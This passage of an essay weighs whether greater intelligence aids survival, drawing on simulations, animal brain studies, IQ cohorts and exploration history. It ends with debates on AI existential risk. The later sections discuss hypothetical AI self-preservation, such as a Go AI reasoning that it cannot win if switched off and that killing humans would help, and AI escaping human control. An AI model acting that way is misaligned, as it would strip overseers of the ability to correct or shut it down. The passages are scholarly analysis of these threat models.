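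A single agent with a memory of 3 among 250 with a memory of 2 was right about 99.8% of the time, because it alone could predict the crowd. But a lone agent with a memory of 8 among agents with a memory of 4 did no better than coin-tossing. It received more information than it could use, since it had 256 possible histories to deal with and only 48 neurons in the layer that processed them.

Wakeling and Bak conclude that intelligence can't be separated from success in a particular environment, but their own results suggest that it can. If all the other agents acquired a memory of 3, the successful agent would lose its advantage without any change in its own abilities. It seems clearer to say that those abilities became less valuable.

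These results are consistent with Good's theorem because it compares one agent's prospects with and without an observation while holding other agents' behaviour fixed. In these cases, everyone gets the same information and changes their behaviour. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reviews earlier theory on such games. According to that theory, good collective results depend more on varied behaviour than on individual sophistication.

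Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven small language models compete for a shared resource, such as charging points for cars. When there was room for fewer than half of them, populations of varied models that learned from experience overloaded the resource more often than the simplest population did. When there was room for clearly more than half, the varied populations almost never overloaded it. The comparison under scarcity favors the simplest agents, because Johnson built them to try for the resource at exactly the right average rate, while the others weren't told its capacity.

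When the resource had room for only one agent, the most sophisticated population overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds, yet some of its members won 84% of the time. An agent also won if it held back during an overload, so these members probably won mostly by staying away rather than by getting to charge.

Better sensors look more useful in the simulations that Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*. They let populations of agents, sometimes more than 60,000, evolve without any given goal. The agents had to find water, energy and building material to survive and reproduce, and their offspring inherited slightly altered neural networks. Populations with a compass evolved long trips inland for food and back to the water. Those that could also see nearby squares became better at foraging and at attacking others.

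These behaviours appeared more reliably in large worlds. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) reports that in small worlds, early accidents or harmful mutations could wipe out useful behaviour. A small population may therefore never evolve to use a helpful sense, or may stop using it. Better attacks also help the attacker but harm its neighbour, so better eyesight throughout a population doesn't necessarily lengthen the average life.

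### Environments that penalise the more able

Sometimes others react to the ability itself. A kidnapper may release a hostage who can't identify anyone and kill one who can. People may prefer a partner who plainly can't cheat them. The more able agent then does worse even if it makes no mistakes, unless it can hide its ability convincingly.

Understanding slightly more can also leave someone worse off. For example, three motorists might be stuck in snow. The first doesn't think of using the engine for heat, and shivers until help comes. The second runs the engine without realising that snow has blocked the exhaust, and dies of carbon monoxide poisoning. The third clears the exhaust first and stays warm. Running the engine had the higher expected utility given the second motorist's beliefs, but those beliefs left out the danger. Good's theorem uses the agent's own probabilities, so it doesn't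 rule out this outcome.

Any ability could be a disadvantage in some environment, and the no-free-lunch theorem suggests that no ability would help on average if every conceivable environment counted equally. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence avoids this by weighting environments unequally, but it also makes greater intelligence an advantage by definition, at least on average over those environments. Testing whether intelligence helps agents survive therefore requires a definition based on how an agent thinks or learns.

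### When each position is right

Noticing more events helps when the agent values survival and what it notices changes which action is best for survival. The agent also has to respond correctly and in time, and the benefit has to outweigh the drawbacks of noticing. Any advantage must remain after others react. A bird that remembers where the food is hidden meets these conditions. An agent with a rare insight among predictable rivals can meet them too, but may stop doing so once the rivals share the insight.

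The second position is right about sensitivity that fails one of these conditions, such as sensitivity to the 1,000 irrelevant bits or a forager's accuracy beyond the threshold. But it goes too far in claiming that greater intelligence *only* makes an agent depend on more events. Working out which of the 1,001 bits matters takes intelligence, and an agent that does so can safely ignore the rest. A more intelligent agent may therefore respond to fewer events than a less intelligent one and live longer because of it.

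So neither position holds for all agents and environments. The first could plausibly hold on average across the environments agents live in, but finding out how common the favourable conditions are requires evidence from real animals and people, not just models.

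## Comparing survival in animals and people of different ability

Outside a model, nobody can vary an animal's intelligence while keeping its body, resources and surroundings the same. Biologists instead compare species with larger and smaller brains, breed animals for ability, or test wild birds and record how long they live. Psychologists have followed tens of thousands of people from a school intelligence test to old age.

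### Larger brains and longer lives

According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, large brains evolved because they help animals survive changing conditions by adjusting their behaviour. An animal that can learn about a new food or predator can respond to it before its species has evolved an instinct to do so. If the hypothesis is right, species in changeable places should have larger brains for their body size, and larger-brained species should tend to live longer.

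Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, tested the first prediction on 1,217 species. They measured brain volume by filling museum skulls with lead shot, and used 15 years of satellite data to estimate how much plant growth varied across each species' range. Among birds that stay in one region all year, those in more variable places had larger brains for their size. Most of the differences in brain size reflect body size. Environmental variation explained only 4% of the differences overall, but 44% among owls. The birds' ancestors may already have had large brains when they moved into these regions, in which case large brains may have helped them settle there but didn't evolve because of the climate.

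Studies of birds also support the second prediction. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* (Minias and Podlaszczuk, 2017) found that, among 384 species, those with larger brains for their size had longer maximum lifespans. However, a species' maximum lifespan in the data depends on how many birds people have recorded. *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots* (Smeele, Conde and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by estimating the average age at death from the zoo records of 133,818 parrots. Life expectancy ranged from under two years in one small species to over 35 in the scarlet macaw, and was again higher in species with larger brains for their size.

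According to a rival explanation, the expensive brain hypothesis, a large brain takes a long time to grow, so parents have to invest more in each of their young, which slows the whole course of life. If that were the only reason for the link, brain size would stop predicting lifespan after allowing for development time and the number of eggs. When Smeele and colleagues allowed for both, the effect of brain size shrank only from 0.22 to 0.18. It was 0.16 in a smaller set of species for which they could also allow for the age at first breeding. The effect is modest, but slow development doesn't seem to explain it. Causation could also run the other way, since a long-lived species has more time to benefit from what it learns.

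Zoo parrots face few predators and little hunger, so their brains weren't saving them from those dangers. The hypothesis can still explain why large-brained species live longer in zoos. If these species lose fewer adults to outside dangers in the wild, more of their adults live long enough to benefit from a well-maintained body, so evolution favours slower ageing. The parrot study therefore supports a claim about how species evolved, but it doesn't show that a clever parrot outlives a dull one of the same species.

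### Small brains in harsh places

Grouse live all year in some of the coldest and least predictable places on Earth, yet have some of the smallest brains of any bird relative to body size. In *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, Fristoe and Botero (2019) sorted 1,280 non-migratory species by climate. In most of the world, relative brain size roughly follows a bell curve. Where winters are harsh and temperatures vary most, small brains like those of grouse are unusually common, but so are large ones, and medium-sized ones are almost absent.

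Many of the large-brained birds there get through the winter by storing food, searching in groups or switching between ways of feeding. The small-brained ones eat buds, twigs and conifer needles, which are available all winter but require a large gut to digest. Their large bodies resist cold and store fat, and they produce many young, so their numbers recover after a bad year. Brains and guts both use a lot of energy, and a bird with a medium-sized brain may not do well enough at either strategy. Migratory birds that breed in the same regions show no such gap in brain size, which suggests that winter causes the gap.

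The same changeable environment can therefore favour either flexible behaviour or a tough body with a plain diet. The second strategy also protects the population more than the individual, because producing many young replaces the birds that die but does not prevent their deaths.

### Brain size and extinction

Large brains can make a species more vulnerable to extinction because they are linked to slower reproduction. Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, studied 474 species using path analysis, a statistical method that separates direct effects from those that pass through other traits. Mammals with larger brains for their size had longer pregnancies, weaned their young later and had smaller litters. These traits were associated with a higher risk category on the Red List, the international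 register of threatened species. Brain size had no direct effect on extinction risk in the full sample, but in primates, larger brains were associated with greater risk both directly and indirectly.

Older extinctions show the opposite pattern. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 50 mammal species that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago with 291 living ones. The survivors' brains were 53% larger for their body size after allowing for differences between the main groups of mammals, or 14% larger after a fuller correction for shared ancestry. UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* reports a similar result for carnivores over 40 million years. Eric Abelson, who did that research, had earlier found that living mammals with larger brains are more likely to be endangered,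 and he thinks humans have changed which traits protect a species.

That may be right. Learning to avoid a hunter with a spear is probably easier than learning to live without a forest. But humans may have caused many of the older extinctions too, so their presence alone can't explain the reversal. The choice of species may also contribute to it. Giant ground sloths and the largest marsupials had small brains and are extinct, so the Red List can't show how badly they would have done today. A study of living mammals might therefore underestimate how much large brains have helped.

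### Why brain size is a weak stand-in for intelligence

These studies use brain size because researchers can't give the same intelligence test to 1,217 species of bird. But a brain also controls the body and processes what the senses detect, so a large one may reflect keen eyesight or fine muscle control. Size is also a poor measure of the number of neurons, since parrots and songbirds have as many neurons in the forebrain as some monkeys with much larger brains.

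Another problem with relative brain size is that it falls when a species evolves a heavier body but its brain stays the same size. Grouse may score low partly because they evolved large bodies that help them survive the winter, not because they lost any ability.

Brain size is some indication of ability. Smeele and colleagues use it partly because birds with relatively larger brains come up with new behaviour more often. But Ashton, Thornton and Ridley (2018), in *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis*, call the relationship between brain anatomy and cognition highly contentious.

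Whether larger brains improve learning is disputed even within one species. Biologists in Sweden bred guppies for larger and smaller brains, and the large-brained females did better in a learning task. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether this meant that larger brains improve learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended the interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). Later, *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* described a test of 96 females in which the correct choice repeatedly switched. By the fifth generation, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons, but brain size didn't predict which learning strategy a fish used.

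### Guppies bred for larger brains

Breeding experiments can separate the effect of brain size from other differences more easily than comparisons between species, which differ in many ways besides their brains. The researchers bred one line of guppies for larger brains and one for smaller brains from each of three separate stocks, so a difference that appears in all three pairs is unlikely to be an accident of ancestry.

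Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, put large-brained and small-brained guppies together in six semi-natural streams with pike cichlids, which eat guppies in the wild. They counted the survivors every week for five months. Large-brained females survived 13.5% better than small-brained ones, but brain size made no detectable difference to male survival. Kotrschal and colleagues suggest that large-brained males are also more colourful, so predators may notice them more easily, which could cancel out any benefit of a larger brain.

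One possible reason for the females' advantage is how they respond to predators. Guppies often approach a predator to inspect it, which is risky. In *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*, van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues (2015) found that large-brained females spent less time inspecting a model predator than small-brained ones did. In groups of four, the large-brained females quickly got used to the model, which looks more like learning that it was harmless than like timidity.

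Without predators, the advantage reversed. In *Large brains, short life*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019) kept guppies from these lines in benign conditions. The large-brained fish had brains 12% larger for their body size and lived 22% shorter lives than the small-brained fish. The effect was similar in both sexes. The likely reason is that energy spent on the brain isn't available for maintaining the rest of the body. Large-brained guppies also had 19% fewer offspring in an earlier experiment that Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues cite.

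Whether a larger brain helps a fish survive therefore depends on how much danger predators pose in its stream. Suppose that a larger brain lowers the risk of death from predators by 20% and raises the risk from all other causes by 28%, enough to shorten life by 22% where there are no predators. If both risks are constant over time, the larger brain lengthens life only where predators kill more than 1.4 small-brained fish for each one that dies of other causes.

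The guppy results need not conflict with the finding that larger-brained parrot species live longer even in zoos, where they face no predators. In parrots, slower ageing could evolve alongside larger brains over millions of years. The guppies were bred for only a few generations, and selected only for brain size.

### Fruit flies bred for learning

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki avoided the problem of brain size by breeding fruit flies for learning itself. In each generation, they let the flies lay eggs on two fruit-flavoured jellies, one of which contained bitter quinine. They then offered the flies the same flavours without quinine and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the flavour that hadn't been bitter, so flies that remembered which flavour to avoid had more descendants.

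In 2003 Mery and Kawecki reported that larvae of flies bred to learn better did worse than larvae from unselected lines when competing for scarce food. In 2008 Kawecki's group, led by Joep Burger, found that the better learners also lived 15% shorter lives on average. The group then tested flies bred for long life and found that, when young, they learned almost 40% less well than ordinary flies.

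The second comparison makes it less likely that the shorter lives were an accident of breeding, because the trade-off appears in both directions. In these tests, though, learning could not help the flies find more food or escape a predator. The experiments therefore measure the drawbacks of better learning without its benefits, and better learning might still help wild flies overall.

### Chickadees and magpies

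Better evidence would come from testing wild animals individually and seeing what happens to them. Mountain chickadees are North American birds that hide seeds in autumn and depend on finding them in winter. Benjamin Sonnenberg and colleagues set up groups of eight feeders that identified each bird by an electronic tag. Only one feeder in each group gave food to a given bird, and the team judged a bird's memory for places by how few wrong feeders it visited. In 2019 they reported that young birds that did better on this test were more likely to survive their first winter. In 2024 Joseph Welklin and colleagues reported that, among 227 chickadees, those with better spatial learning and memory lived longer.

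This is some of the most direct evidence that a cognitive ability helps wild animals survive, though healthier birds might both learn better and live longer. The ability is specific to remembering places, which the birds rely on to find their winter food. It needn't come with greater flexibility. One study listed by Ashton and colleagues found that mountain chickadees from higher, harsher places were less flexible when they had to relearn a location. Birds that can remember thousands of hiding places may also be slow to forget old ones.

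Ashton and colleagues looked for a more general ability in wild Australian magpies from 14 groups of three to 12 birds. They tested self-control, memory for places, learning which colour marked food, and relearning when the colours switched. Birds that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, so a single factor, like the g factor in people, could summarise their scores. Females with higher scores had more successful nests and more young that survived to independence. The scores predicted this breeding success better than the mother's body mass or her success at finding food.

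Those results concern reproduction, not the mother's survival. Birds in larger groups also scored higher, and this link appeared only as young birds grew up, so group life probably helps develop the ability. Perhaps a large group also makes it easier to raise young. Ashton and colleagues didn't move birds between groups, so they couldn't prove that cleverness itself produced the extra offspring. They note that studies of other animals have variously found a positive relationship, a negative one or none between test performance and biological success.

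Neither study shows that generally more intelligent animals live longer. The chickadee study provides the better evidence on survival, but only for one specific ability. The magpie study did look at general ability, but its evidence is about reproduction.

### School test scores and length of life

There is much more evidence for people. On 4 June 1947, teachers gave a 45-minute reasoning test to 70,805 eleven-year-olds, almost every child in Scotland born in 1936. Čukić, Brett and colleagues (2017), in *Childhood IQ and survival to 79*, followed 66,616 of them. About 65% of the highest-scoring fifth were still alive at 79, compared with about 45% of the lowest-scoring fifth. For each standard deviation (15 IQ points) increase in a child's score, the risk of dying at any given age was about 20% lower. The risk fell fairly steadily across the whole range of scores, so a few children with serious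 disorders at the bottom can't explain the pattern.

*Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death* (Calvin, Batty and colleagues, 2017) used the same survey to look at causes of death. A test score one standard deviation higher went with a 28% lower risk of death from respiratory disease, 25% from coronary heart disease, 19% from injury and 18% from cancers related to smoking. For cancers unrelated to smoking, the risk was 4% lower, which could be chance.

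Children from better-off families might score higher and live longer for separate reasons, so Calvin and colleagues checked how much the link between scores and survival weakened when they allowed for such differences. The original survey had no information about adult life, so they used a similar group from the west of Scotland to allow for differences in adulthood.

| What the comparison allows for | Sample | How much weaker the link becomes |
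|---|---|---|
| School attended | Whole survey | 0–30% |
| Father's job, crowding at home and school absence | 4,031 survey members | 7–26% |
| Smoking | West of Scotland adults | 12–27% for most causes, 50% for lung cancer |
| Smoking, adult social class and self-rated health | West of Scotland adults | 27–65% |

The ranges cover different causes of death. Childhood circumstances explain a modest part of the link, and adult circumstances and habits explain considerably more.

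Measures of social class miss much of what a family passes on. Iveson, Čukić and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligence and all-cause mortality in the 6-Day Sample*, therefore compared 727 members of the survey with 1,580 of their younger siblings. Within families, a score one standard deviation higher still went with a 21% lower risk of death. The figure was 24% before adjustment, or 27% after allowing for sex and family size. So upbringing isn't the main explanation, but genes might be, because siblings share only about half of the genetic variants that differ between people.

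### Why higher scorers live longer

No single adjustment can properly account for education in these comparisons. Adjusting for it weakens the link between intelligence and survival, often more than adjusting for childhood class does. But intelligence affects how far people get at school, so if more schooling helps people live longer, comparing only those with equal schooling hides part of the effect of intelligence. A child can also get more schooling because of rich parents or a good local school, and leaving education out would then credit intelligence with the benefits of that schooling.

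In *Outsmarting Mortality*, Weiss, Deary and Batty consider several explanations for why people with higher intelligence scores live longer. These people smoke less, exercise more and may see a doctor sooner. They also tend to have safer jobs and live in safer places, which protects them through their social position rather than directly through their thinking. A third explanation, the system-integrity hypothesis, is that a high score is a sign of a well-built body, including an efficient brain, so intelligence need not itself prolong life.

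Reaction times support this third explanation. Pressing a button when a light comes on takes little reasoning, yet *Reaction times match IQ for major causes of mortality* found that how quickly people do it predicts death about as well as an intelligence test does. Weiss and colleagues add that test scores no longer predict mortality after adjusting for reaction time. Čukić and colleagues cite twin research estimating that genes account for 85–95% of the link between intelligence and lifespan. That estimate is compatible with system integrity, but also with genes affecting intelligence, which then affects smoking and choice of job.

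System integrity alone does not easily explain the pattern of cancers, because a generally sounder body should resist cancers of every kind. The link with smoking-related cancers points to habits instead. In a study of Swedish conscripts, higher scorers were more likely to get skin cancer, perhaps because they took more holidays in the sun. The single measure of smoking in the west of Scotland study may also miss much of smoking's lifetime harm.

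All of these explanations probably contribute, but nobody knows how much each one does, and their relative importance may change over time. Many people born in 1936 smoked, and many worked in mines, shipyards and factories. Calvin and colleagues suggest that the link between test scores and death could be weaker in later generations, who smoke less and inhale fewer harmful substances at work.

### Whether more intelligent people are more sensitive

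If greater intelligence mainly makes people respond to more of what happens around them, very intelligent people might worry more and react more strongly to their surroundings. In 2018 Ruth Karpinski and colleagues proposed that a "hyper brain" goes with a "hyper body". They surveyed 3,715 members of American Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on an intelligence test. About 20% reported a diagnosed anxiety disorder, compared with about 10% of Americans, and 33% reported environmental allergies such as hay fever, compared with 11% of Americans.

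The survey can't support such a general conclusion. Most people who could join Mensa don't, and those who feel anxious or out of place may be more likely to join. Members with health problems may also be more willing to answer a survey about health. The national figures came from other studies, where people weren't asked the same questions in the same way.

Camille Williams and colleagues made a better comparison in 2022 with UK Biobank, a large British health study. They compared 16,137 participants whose general ability was at least two standard deviations above the national average with 236,273 participants in the normal range. The high scorers had about 31% lower odds of general anxiety. UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier than the public, but both groups came from the same pool of volunteers.

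The high scorers still had 13–33% higher odds of several allergic conditions. This difference is much smaller than the one in the Mensa survey, but it seems real. It is poor evidence that intelligent people are more sensitive to events, because hay fever is an immune reaction to pollen, and people can get it without noticing the pollen. Spearman's old finding that children with higher intelligence grades could distinguish pitches and weights more finely is closer to the claim, but telling two notes apart is quite different from being upset by them.

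### Franklin's men and the Netsilik

In 1845 the British explorer John Franklin set out with two ships to find a sea route through the Arctic. The ice trapped the ships near King William Island in 1846, and Franklin and the 128 men with him eventually died, many from hunger and disease. Inuit had lived in the area for centuries. The local group, the Netsilik, hunted seals through holes in the ice, built snow houses and made warm clothes from skins.

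In a 2011 paper, *The cultural niche*, Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argued that Franklin's men were as intelligent as the Inuit and had about two years to work out how to live there, but failed because they lacked local knowledge. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to dress, hunt and travel, and his crew survived. Boyd and colleagues concluded that people live in so many habitats because they inherit techniques that generations have gradually improved and no individual could invent alone.

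They were arguing against a 2010 paper by the psychologist Steven Pinker, *The cognitive niche*. Pinker argued that humans succeed by reasoning about cause and effect. A hunter can work out how an animal will behave and build a trap for it, and the animal's species can't evolve a defence fast enough. Language then lets people share what they have worked out, so one person's discovery benefits the rest.

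Franklin's expedition is weaker evidence than it seems. Amundsen had a crew of six, whereas more than a hundred of Franklin's men were still alive when they left the ships. The land and ice around them might not have fed that many people even if they had all hunted like the Netsilik. Franklin's men were also ill by then. Amundsen, moreover, had planned from the start to learn from the people he met.

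An Australian case allows a cleaner comparison because it involves members of the same party. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King were starving at Cooper Creek. They ate large amounts of nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate, but they grew weaker. Nardoo contains a substance that destroys vitamin B1, and they may not have prepared it safely. Burke and Wills died. King joined the Yandruwandha, whose knowledge and generosity kept him alive until a rescue party arrived. One survivor is weak evidence for a general rule.

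Neither case shows where such knowledge came from. Somebody may have reasoned out how to make nardoo safe, or people may have tried many methods and kept the one that didn't make them ill. Boyd and colleagues favour copying and gradual selection, partly because people often follow useful customs without understanding them. In Fiji, for example, pregnant women avoid certain fish that are likely to contain toxins, but they don't agree on why. That custom is evidence against Pinker's view if he means that people understand most of what they do, but reasoning could still be one source of new techniques, and learning from the Netsilik took intelligence too.

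The disagreement is therefore mostly about origins. Boyd and colleagues seem to be right that competence in finding local food helps a stranger who has a few months to avoid starving more than high general ability does. The quickest way to gain that competence is to ask someone who lives there.

### Individuals who live longer and a species at risk

A trait can help every individual who has it and still endanger the species. In *If Only We Were Smarter!*, Torres (2010), also known by the pen name Philippe Verdoux, rejects the assumption that more intelligence would make humanity safer. Our ancestors made better tools as their brains grew, and with those tools they probably helped wipe out many large animals. Average IQ scores rose during the twentieth century, when humanity first became able to destroy itself. Torres cites expert estimates of a 25–50% chance of self-annihilation within a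 century and sees a strong correlation between intelligence and destructive power.

Torres is right to separate this question from individual survival. Reading the label on a poison or giving up smoking protects one person at a time. A nuclear war or an engineered disease could kill nearly everyone at once, much as a drought threatens a whole population of plants. Suppose new technology lowers each person's yearly risk of death from 2% to 1%, but adds a 0.1% yearly risk that everyone dies. If the risks stay constant, a person can expect to live about 90 years instead of 50, while the species can expect to last only about 1,000 years.

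The historical evidence for blaming intelligence is weaker. The human population kept growing despite the extinction of mammoths. The expert estimates are largely guesses, since nobody has observed a civilisation like ours end itself. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that humans became powerful through tools without any comparable change in their brains. Differences in intelligence over the last few thousand years therefore probably explain little of the increase in danger.

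Even if intelligence created the danger, more intelligence wouldn't necessarily increase it now. The weapons already exist, so becoming less intelligent wouldn't necessarily make people safer. More intelligence could help people to control the weapons or to invent worse ones. Which effect would be larger depends on who becomes more intelligent and what they want, and we can't infer that from the history of stone tools.

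## Checking arguments about advanced AI for a change of meaning

Torres used one word for both the abilities of individual brains and the destructive power of whole civilisations. Arguments about advanced AI often use "intelligence" just as loosely, so its meaning can change from one premise to the next.

The earlier check, putting an author's definition in place of the word, doesn't work if the author gives no definition, or several. The reader then has to work out the meaning from how the author defends each premise:

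1. Write out the premises and the conclusion.
2. In each premise, replace "intelligence" with the exact notion that its defence relies on.
3. Check whether the conclusion still follows. If the notions differ, try a single notion throughout and ask whether every premise is still believable.

It would be unfair to stop as soon as two notions differ, because the argument may only need better wording.

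### The argument for existential risk

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examined what they take to be the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity. They reconstruct it like this:

- **Singularity claim:** It is realistic to expect superintelligent AI, and people wouldn't be able to control it.
- **Orthogonality thesis:** An agent can have any goals, however intelligent it is.
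- **Conclusion:** Superintelligent AI might therefore bring about human extinction.

People defend the singularity claim by predicting that AI will reach roughly human level and then improve itself or build better successors. Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He leaves open how such an intellect works and whether it is conscious.

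The orthogonality thesis is also Bostrom's. In his own, more careful wording, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle accompany more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, with agents possible at almost any point between them, so an extremely capable AI might care only about making paperclips. Here Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, "the capacity for instrumental reasoning", which is skill at finding means to an end, whatever that end is.

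Müller and Cannon conclude that the singularity claim is about general intelligence, like ours but greater, while the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence. They accept each premise when "intelligence" has the meaning that suits it, but the argument is then invalid, because the AI that escapes control isn't the kind that could have any goal. General intelligence may well include instrumental intelligence, but they reply that the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part.

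### The dilemma

When both premises are about general intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt that a mind far more intelligent than ours could have just any goal. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to count grains of sand, for example, could come to see this as a waste of a life. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a more intelligent mind couldn't do the same.

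Suppose instead that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo had a lot of it for Go, but posed no threat because it had no information about anything beyond the board. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro has imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous when it realises that electricity, computing power and its own survival would help it win. To realise this, it has to look beyond the game and reconsider what is relevant. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why an AI that can widen its view that far would not also consider whether winning is worth it.

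Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary "AlphaGo+++". Defenders of the argument suppose that it can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and can also think that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it apparently can't think that some things matter more than Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

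They also consider two ways to repair the argument. One is to assume that no goal is better than any other, so the AI couldn't discover a better one by reflecting. The other is to assume that the AI would see that its goal was wrong but have no motivation to change it. They think both assumptions need a defence that supporters of the argument haven't given.

### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can hardly think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal.

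Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since people can. It would also act on whatever goals it ended up with, because in AI theory a system's goal is what it acts to achieve. How often it would reflect on its final goal is an open question and may depend on its design, but he expects it to change that goal rarely, if ever. A paperclip maximiser deciding whether ecosystems would be a better goal than paperclips could compare the two only by how many paperclips each would lead to. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so the maximiser would keep its original goal.

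In exceptional cases, a paperclip maximiser would change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until something worthier turns up".

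In discussing the thoughts that AlphaGo+++ supposedly can't have, Häggström distinguishes considering a claim from concluding that it is true. A superintelligence can consider anything that people can, but it won't conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, and greater intelligence makes that conclusion less likely. One of Müller and Cannon's examples is the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If utility means wins at Go, the claim is false, and the machine is right to reject it. If utility means pleasure minus suffering, the machine can accept the claim without caring about it.

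Häggström admits that the reply fails if what he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order" is true. This combines three disputed claims: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that an agent that knows them must act on them. If all three are true, the maximiser would probably abandon paperclips. He also concedes that his answer to Lindenfors was a little circular, because it assumed that stable final goals are possible.

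Even if the Tall Order is true, we might not be safe. If pleasure is all that matters morally, a superintelligence would have reason to turn human bodies into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Häggström doubts the Tall Order but gives it some probability, which lowers his estimate of the risk without bringing it to zero. He puts the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%.

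He also mentions an intermediate possibility, suggested by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, that an AI's goals might drift towards one of several stable end points. Designers would then have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis implies, and would need to start the AI off near a good end point.

### One notion in both premises

General intelligence, as Müller and Cannon use the term, covers more domains than the instrumental intelligence of AlphaGo and also includes reflection on final goals. These two features don't have to go together. Legg and Hutter's definition, which Müller and Cannon count as instrumental, requires success in a wide range of environments. So a defender of the argument can use "instrumental competence across many domains" in both premises.

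| Meaning of "intelligence" in both premises | Singularity claim | Orthogonality thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental competence in one domain, such as Go | False | Plausible |
| General intelligence that tends to correct its final goals | Plausible | Doubtful |
| Instrumental competence across many domains | Plausible | Plausible |

The argument no longer changes its meaning when it uses the notion in the last row. Häggström claims that all intelligence is instrumental, but he needs only the claim that planning, research, persuasion and hacking are, since those are the abilities that could put an AI out of control.

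The line between AlphaGo+++'s two thoughts also looks less arbitrary. The thought that it can't win when turned off is about how to win, whereas the thought that some things matter more than winning is about what to want. A skilled fraudster understands well what hurts people and which promises they will trust, and this understanding makes the fraud more effective. Müller and Cannon would need to show that broad competence tends to bring better final goals, and the fact that people sometimes revise their goals doesn't show this.

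The repaired argument still has gaps. The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. To conclude that the risk is serious, one must also argue that developers could quite easily produce an AI with harmful goals, by mistake or on purpose. Whether the AI would escape control depends on its resources and authority as well as its competence. Häggström's account of why goals stay fixed also assumes an agent that judges everything by one definite final goal. People don't seem to work that way, and a model trained on their writing may not either. That wouldn't make the model safe, because its goals could change for the worse.

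So Müller and Cannon are right that the argument often changes its meaning, but correcting this does not defeat the argument. The remaining dispute is about what goals AI systems will have and how well people can control them.

### The intelligence explosion

In 1965, I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an "intelligence explosion". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be "left far behind". Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, consider the claim that vastly superhuman AI would probably follow human-level AI in this way.

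Good's definition covers all intellectual activities, but his argument uses only one of them, AI research. A machine that far surpassed people at AI research could start the process even if it couldn't write a good novel. So the argument doesn't strictly require general intelligence, but replacing it with "competence at AI research" raises three difficulties.

AI research consists of many tasks, including having ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Suppose AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their usual speed. Research would go ten times as fast, and making the AI better at its part wouldn't speed it up further. To remove that limit, AI has to be competent at all of AI research. Since research involves dealing with unfamiliar problems, this may take a good deal of general intelligence.

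Each generation also has to arrive sooner than the last. Suppose the first machine takes 12 months to design its successor, and every generation works twice as fast as the one before. If each new design takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the steps take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and in theory infinitely many of them fit into four years. If each design takes three times as much work, the steps take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down, even though the machines are just as good at research. Vinding adds in *When Machines Improve Machines* that even a million times as many agents writing software would soon run short of hardware and energy. On this view, the question is whether the whole economy can grow explosively.

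Finally, Good's conclusion is about intelligence in general, but the revised premise is only about AI research. A defender can answer that a superb AI researcher would build systems for the other domains. In a debate with Yudkowsky about UberTool, an imaginary company that could enter and dominate most industries, the economist Robin Hanson asked what would convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance of doing so. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of animal or human brains. Skill at AI research probably carries over best to domains where a system can practise quickly and check its own answers. It may help less where success depends on slow experience, such as earning the trust of voters.

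### How much AI research is automated

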